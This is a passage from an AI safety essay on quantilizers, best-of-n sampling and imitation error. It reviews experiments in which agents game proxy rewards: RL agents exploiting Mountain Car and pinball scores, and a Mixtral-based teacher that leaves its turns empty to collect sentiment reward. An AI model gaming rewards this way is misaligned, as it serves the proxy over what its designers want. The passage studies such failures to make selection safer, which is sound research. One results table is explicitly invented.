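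A quantilizer that selects one step at a time needs a base that predicts single steps accurately in the situations its earlier selections lead to. After ten choices from the top 10%, the agent may have a history that people would produce once in ten billion attempts, and the training data are unlikely to contain anything like it. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* analyzes a similar problem with safety filters. A filter added only after training can take an imitator into states from which it never learned to recover, and the imitation error can then grow with the square of the number of steps. If the filter is also present during training, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This suggests training a quantilizer's base on human demonstrations in the situations that the quantilizer reaches, though human behaviour in such unusual situations has no long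 safety record.

Units of intermediate length are a possible compromise. In robotics, some imitators predict several actions at once, a method called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that over T steps, a small training error can grow by a factor of 2^T when a policy chooses one action at a time, but only by about (k+1)^(T/k) when it predicts chunks of k actions. For 100 steps, chunks of ten reduce the factor from about 10^30 to about 3 × 10^10. The improvement depends on the model fitting the demonstrator over each whole chunk, so the trade-off is the same as with plans. For a quantilizer, selecting once per chunk reduces the worst-case factor from (1/q)^T to (1/q)^(T/k), which is still enormous for a long text.

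If an agent makes many plans, each plan is itself a step in a longer sequence. The best unit to quantilize over is therefore probably the shortest one whose harms don't depend on what the agent does in other units. Separate answers to unrelated customers might qualify, but successive changes to the same software would not.

A pessimistic imitation handles length better in one respect, because its guarantee doesn't weaken as outputs get longer. If it gives every next step no more probability than people do, it also gives every whole plan no more probability than people do, because multiplying the steps' probabilities preserves the inequality. However, the unassigned probability accumulates, which makes the imitation less useful for long outputs. An imitation that leaves 15% unassigned at each step assigns a total of only about 20% to whole plans after ten steps, and less than 1% after 29.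 At q = 0.01, the agent then has to start asking people for help.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) similarly lets an imitator abstain partway through a task, with guarantees that hold even if the world responds to its actions differently than it did in training. Stopping partway is safe when writing an essay, but it could be harmful during surgery or a lane change.

### Limiting where the agent ends up

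Selecting among states of the world also avoids the growing factor. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tests an agent that quantilizes over high-reward states in a small grid. One faulty tile shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions bring the most reward, spends almost all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilizing agent observes a similar reward but earns a much higher true reward, though its results vary much more between runs. Extra goal tiles help because picking evenly among the faulty tile and the goal tiles would be right 50% of the time with one goal tile and 80% with four. Selecting among high-scoring policies could work much worse, because many policies may lead to the same faulty tile.

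This method doesn't need a human policy, true or learned, but that means it can't draw on humans' safety record. It relies on faulty states being a small share of the high-scoring ones. It also needs a value estimate for every fixed policy, which makes it impractical outside small environments.

Kosoy's quantilal control keeps a reference policy, which could be a human one. It applies to a Markov decision process, a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, counting later times less. The agent maximizes

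average reward − η · (largest ratio of its own Z(s) to the reference policy's),

where η sets how much the agent avoids unfamiliar states. If hidden cost is a sum of penalties for being in particular states, an agent that keeps this ratio below 100 has at most 100 times the reference policy's expected cost, however many steps it takes. On the clifftop, the limit applies directly to the time spent at the bottom. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an algorithm can find the best such policy in a time polynomial in the size of the problem.

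Assuming that costs depend only on the current state excludes the stock-trading case, unless the state includes the whole record of trades. The state could then take up to 2^1,000,000 values, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would be too slow to use.

Kosoy's definition also takes the reference policy and how the world works as given. If a learned imitation replaces the human policy, the bound depends on how often the imitation visits each state, so the imitation's accumulated errors affect the bound again. In the three-state world, the expert never enters the third state, so an agent limited by the expert's visits could never enter it either. With an imitation as the reference, the agent could spend up to 100 times as long there as the imitation does.

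In a small world, a designer might count how often people visit each state instead of learning an imitation. This step is not in Kosoy's work, but it follows from the earlier point that raw frequencies are correct on average. If a policy visits each state at most 100 times as often as the records show, its expected cost, averaged over possible datasets, is at most 100 times people's. However, if the agent can end up by chance in a state missing from the records, there may be no policy that meets this limit. Kosoy planned a version that would learn the reference policy from an advisor while the agent acts, and expected its guarantee to include a term for how often the advisor falls into traps.

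## What happens when systems select from learned imitations

An imitation's errors matter most when the proxy ranks them near the top, where errors with total probability ε can make up ε/q of a quantilizer's choices. Experiments have only partly established how often real proxies rank errors that highly. An early study built quantilizers from human play in simple games. Later work on language models used two methods related to quantilization, reinforcement learning under a KL limit and best-of-n sampling.

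### Quantilizers trained on human play

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy is how far right the car is at each moment, so lingering on the right-hand hill scores higher than finishing. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and travel far, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends there.

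To train each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded human games by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and used behaviour cloning to train a network to copy the players' moves in those games. His methods section gives quantiles from 0.125 to 0.5, but his plots show 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. He compared these agents with a pure imitator (q = 1) and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy alone.

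| Game | Recorded human games | Games in the top 1% | Quantilizers' true reward, compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | About 9 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | About 38 | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | About 4 | Somewhat worse |

In all three games, the reinforcement learning agent scored highly on the proxy but poorly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat that agent. Carey's abstract says that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but quantilization beat imitation only in Hopper.

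The theorem gave a useful guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward can only be a penalty. The method did best in Hopper, which had no such guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how badly a quantilizer can do but doesn't guarantee that it will beat imitation. Among the human Hopper players, leaning forward correlated with better performance, so the top-ranked games were better games to copy. In Video Pinball, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell.

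Carey names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The agent has only a sample of human games, and the trained network only approximates the quantilized distribution. The theorem also requires the agent to pick one of the players' moves at random, but in Hopper the agent used the average of the moves its network predicted. Players could push each joint forward, push it backward or leave it alone, so if half would push forward and half backward, the agent does neither.

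The order of the steps also limits what these experiments can show about learned bases. Carey selected among real human games and trained the network afterwards, so the proxy never ranked the network's own behaviour and could not select for its errors. Selecting first is safer in one respect, because the network's errors add to the expected cost without being divided by q. But it leaves the network very little training data. Four games of pinball are hardly enough to learn the game, which may explain some of the poor results there.

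### A teacher that stops talking

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes an experiment that selects directly from a learned model. Mixtral, an openly available language model, writes a student's side of a conversation, and the agent, whose base policy is also Mixtral, writes the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent's reward is a small model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply sounds. Few designers would want a teacher to maximize this rating, though positive replies are a plausible sign of good teaching.

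Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty on each token. The agent ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy, and under a larger penalty it learned nothing. They then built a network with a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

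With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher left its turns empty. An empty turn tends to produce an empty reply, which the rating model scores as a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many of them fit into one conversation and the rewards add up. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After the silence was established, Mixtral itself predicted more of it, so continuing took little of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to change the spacing or reliably force empty replies, but they used almost all of it moving towards silence, with moderate success.

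Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats or Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats or Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20 nats or 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

They then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the average budget per token. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because the switch uses up budget only once and a longer conversation leaves more turns after it. A developer who watched only the per-token figure might instead expect the teacher to behave more like Mixtral.

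Cohen and colleagues argue that the silence comes from a flaw in the imitation. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that its base does in only one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. They find it implausible that even one human teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

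This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how often people fall silent. The figure of 22,000 also applies only to an agent that always falls silent. If the agent does so in half its conversations, the argument works only if people do it less than about once in two billion, which is much harder to be sure of. Mixtral also learned from written text, where a transcript may leave a speaker's line blank for reasons unrelated to teaching. Silence could then imitate the text accurately but teachers poorly.

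The experiment is not a close test of quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, while 10 nats corresponds to a q of about one in 22,000 and 20 nats to one in 485 million. A KL budget also doesn't cap the density ratio, although this network comes closer to a cap than most. It subtracts each token's log ratio from the remaining budget, so an improbable choice leaves it less room to depart from Mixtral, but a single very improbable token can still exceed the budget.

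The failure was also harmless and easy to see. It shows that a limited agent can easily turn an imitation towards simple behaviour that people would find odd, but it doesn't show whether Mixtral gives excess probability to dangerous behaviour. The theorem in the same paper also relies on reward-maximizing policies being simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed this, since silence would be simple whether or not it earned reward.

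A more direct check would take little compute. If Mixtral falls silent once in 22,000 conversations, 100,000 ordinary samples would contain four or five silent ones. Ranking all the samples by reward would show whether a quantilizer at q = 0.01 keeps the silent ones.

### How close best-of-n comes to a quantilizer

Developers often use best-of-n sampling but rarely use quantilizers, so most of the evidence about selection from language models concerns best-of-n. How far this evidence applies to quantilizers depends on how similarly the two methods select outputs.

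Let u be an output's rank, meaning the share of the base's probability that scores below it. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the density ratio between best-of-n and its base as

n·u^(n−1),

assuming that no two outputs have the same score and that no single output has a noticeable probability. The ratio rises smoothly with rank and reaches n only at the very top. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has a ratio of n everywhere above its cut-off and zero below it. The table, calculated from these two formulas, shows how much each method multiplies the probability of errors at different ranks.

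| Where the errors rank | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% | 100 times | 99.5 times |
| Spread over the top 1% | 100 times | 63 times |
| Spread over the next 4% | 0 | 9 times |
| Spread over the bottom 95% | 0 | 0.006 times |

Best-of-n is therefore almost exactly as likely as a quantilizer to select rare errors at the very top of the ranking. It is less likely to select errors spread over the whole top 1%, but it can also select some errors that a quantilizer would discard.

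A designer who compared the methods by KL divergence would think best-of-n more cautious than the quantilizer, although both can make a rare top-scoring error about a hundred times as probable. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that best-of-n has a KL divergence from its base of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this bound is about 3.6 nats, one nat below the quantilizer's 4.6. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but the actual divergence can be far lower. If the base has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

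Ranks can also make a KL penalty safer, because even a vastly overrated error can rank no higher than first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with its rank u to simplify the analysis. An agent with a KL penalty then multiplies base probabilities by e^(λu) before rescaling, where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. It follows from the rescaling that the largest density ratio is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), which is almost exactly 100 at λ = 100. Results about KL-penalized agents therefore carry over to quantilizers much more closely when the score is a rank.

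### When more samples make answers worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what happens when the reward model that ranks the samples is imperfect. They measure its quality by ε², here the average squared gap between its scores and true quality over the base model's outputs. (This ε is separate from the error mass of an imitation.) Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable, so the average squared gap over the chosen outputs is at most n·ε². In effect, this is the quantilizer theorem with the squared scoring error as the cost. The typical gap is therefore at most

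√(n·ε²).

With an ε² of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000. Extra samples also help less and less, because the first few hundred may already include a good answer. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss from scoring errors actually grows at about this rate.

They also tested best-of-n with 8,192 samples per question on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry exam questions (MMLU), and harder mathematics (MATH). The base was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models ranked its answers separately. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini without selection.

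| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The base is the same in every row, so the differences come from the reward model. With the weakest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows, while the reward model's score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports the same pattern on GSM8K. The better reward models still improved accuracy at 8,192 samples, which corresponds to a q of about 0.0001. Strong selection from a learned model can therefore work well on average when the reward model is good.

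Huang and colleagues' alternative resembles a quantilizer. It discards outputs below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. A setting chosen by the designer caps the density ratio, and drawing more samples doesn't raise the cap. In best-of-n, increasing n uses more computation and also makes selection stronger. A quantilizer with a fixed q keeps the strength of selection fixed too, since extra samples only make the estimate of its cut-off more accurate. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, the alternative turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, too small to distinguish from zero. With the two strongest reward models, it made little difference on that task.

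Khalaf and colleagues prove that, when true quality depends on rank, the average true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This makes the best n easy to find if the designer can measure true quality on a set of examples.

One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that was misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. When the proxy was misleading for the top 5%, a tuned, softer form of selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for the truth, with 12,600 scored responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality peaked and then fell. When a proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best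 policy was not to select at all.

A designer can't use such a peak to choose a safe quantile, because average quality reflects common flaws. The second test used about ten million responses, so a disaster that occurs once in a billion responses would have only a 1% chance of appearing among them.

The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an output is worth its rank, so the best of n is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Suppose also that people's disasters rank at the very top. Selection then adds an expected cost of about 0.001 for each sample drawn, and the total value is

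n/(n + 1) − 0.001·n.

The value peaks at about 31 samples. On a calibration set with no disasters, it would appear to keep rising at 31 and at every larger n. If the base is instead the imitation that makes a catastrophic error once in a million outputs, the expected cost is about n, and any selection makes the outcome worse.

### Errors of the scorer and errors of the imitation

When a selected output turns out badly, the reward model may have overrated something that people also do, or the imitation may have produced something people would hardly ever do. A better reward model addresses the first problem, while the second may require a different base distribution.

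A designer could separate them by applying the same score and the same quantile to people's actions and to the model's. Let C(h) be people's expected cost, and let C_q(h) and C_q(m) be the expected costs after selection from people and from the model. Then

C_q(m) − C(h) = [C_q(h) − C(h)] + [C_q(m) − C_q(h)].

The first bracket is the cost that selection would add even with a perfect imitation. The quantilizer theorem limits it to (1/q − 1) times people's expected cost. The second bracket is the added cost due to the imitation, and the theorem doesn't limit it.

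| Study | What the system selects from | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | Recorded human games, which a network then copies | Whether staying close to human play limits the exploitation of a bad proxy |
| Cohen and colleagues | Mixtral, under a KL budget | Whether a limited agent can reach simple, unwanted behaviour |
| Huang and colleagues | Language models, taken as given | When a reward model's errors outweigh the benefit of more samples |
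| Khalaf and colleagues | A language model, taken as given | The same, with a larger reward model standing in for the truth |

The two best-of-n studies can't measure the second bracket because they have no human distribution to compare with. Huang and colleagues allow the base to be any language model, including one already fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. A wrong answer in these experiments counts as the scorer's error, whether or not a person might have written it. Only Cohen and colleagues try to show an error in the imitation, which they infer from what seems plausible for human teachers.

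The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary outputs perfectly but gives the top score to every imitation error, all of which should score zero. If the errors have a total probability of 0.0001 under the base distribution, they add only 0.0001 to ε², so the reward model would look excellent in a test on the base's outputs. But a quantilizer at q = 0.0001 would select only errors.

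### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how the true cost changes as q falls for an imitation trained on humans whose rate of rare harm is known. Such an experiment would measure the second bracket directly.

A program could replace the humans, as in the comparison of a teacher network with its student. A game would be a convenient setting if a simple check can recognize the harm, as Carey's code does by detecting the ball between the bumpers. The agent must not have access to this check, and its score must not depend on it. The experimenter would train an imitation of the program by ordinary prediction, quantilize both at each value of q, and count the harms.

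The table gives invented results for one possible outcome. The program causes harm once in 10,000 decisions, and the score is unrelated to this harm. The imitation reproduces the harm exactly but also makes a harmful error of its own once in 100,000 decisions, and these errors receive the highest scores.

| Quantile q | Harm rate, selecting from the program | Harm rate, selecting from the imitation |
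|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.011% |
| 0.1 | 0.010% | 0.020% |
| 0.01 | 0.010% | 0.11% |
| 0.001 | 0.010% | 1.01% |

Without selection, the imitation looks almost perfect, and distinguishing its harm rate from the program's would take at least eight million judged samples from each. With selection at q = 0.001, 10,000 choices from each would include about one harmful choice from the program and about a hundred from the imitation. Making those choices would still require generating roughly ten million samples from each base.

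The choice of score would matter as much as the choice of imitation. If a score ranked the program's harms and the imitation's extra harms equally high, both rates would rise by the same proportion as q fell, and their ratio would stay at 1.1. The safety bound would then apply to the imitation with a factor of 1.1, which most designers would accept. A rising ratio would mean that the score ranks the imitation's errors above ordinary human failings. The experiment should therefore include several scores, including a trained reward model, since developers use those.

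A third base, made by taking the lowest probability from an ensemble of imitations, would test whether pessimism works in practice. If at every q its harm rate stayed at or below the limit implied by the program's own rate, the experimenter could measure how much proxy utility the method gives up.

Driving might allow a version with real people. At about two crashes per million miles, 100 million recorded trips of ten miles each would include about 2,000 crashes. Ranking the trips by average speed and keeping the fastest 1% would leave a million trips, with about 20 crashes if speed had no effect and more if it did. That would give the human crash rate under selection at q = 0.01. The imitation's crash rate would have to come from a simulator, and the experimenter couldn't tune the simulator's crash rate to match the human one, because the experiment is supposed to measure that rate.
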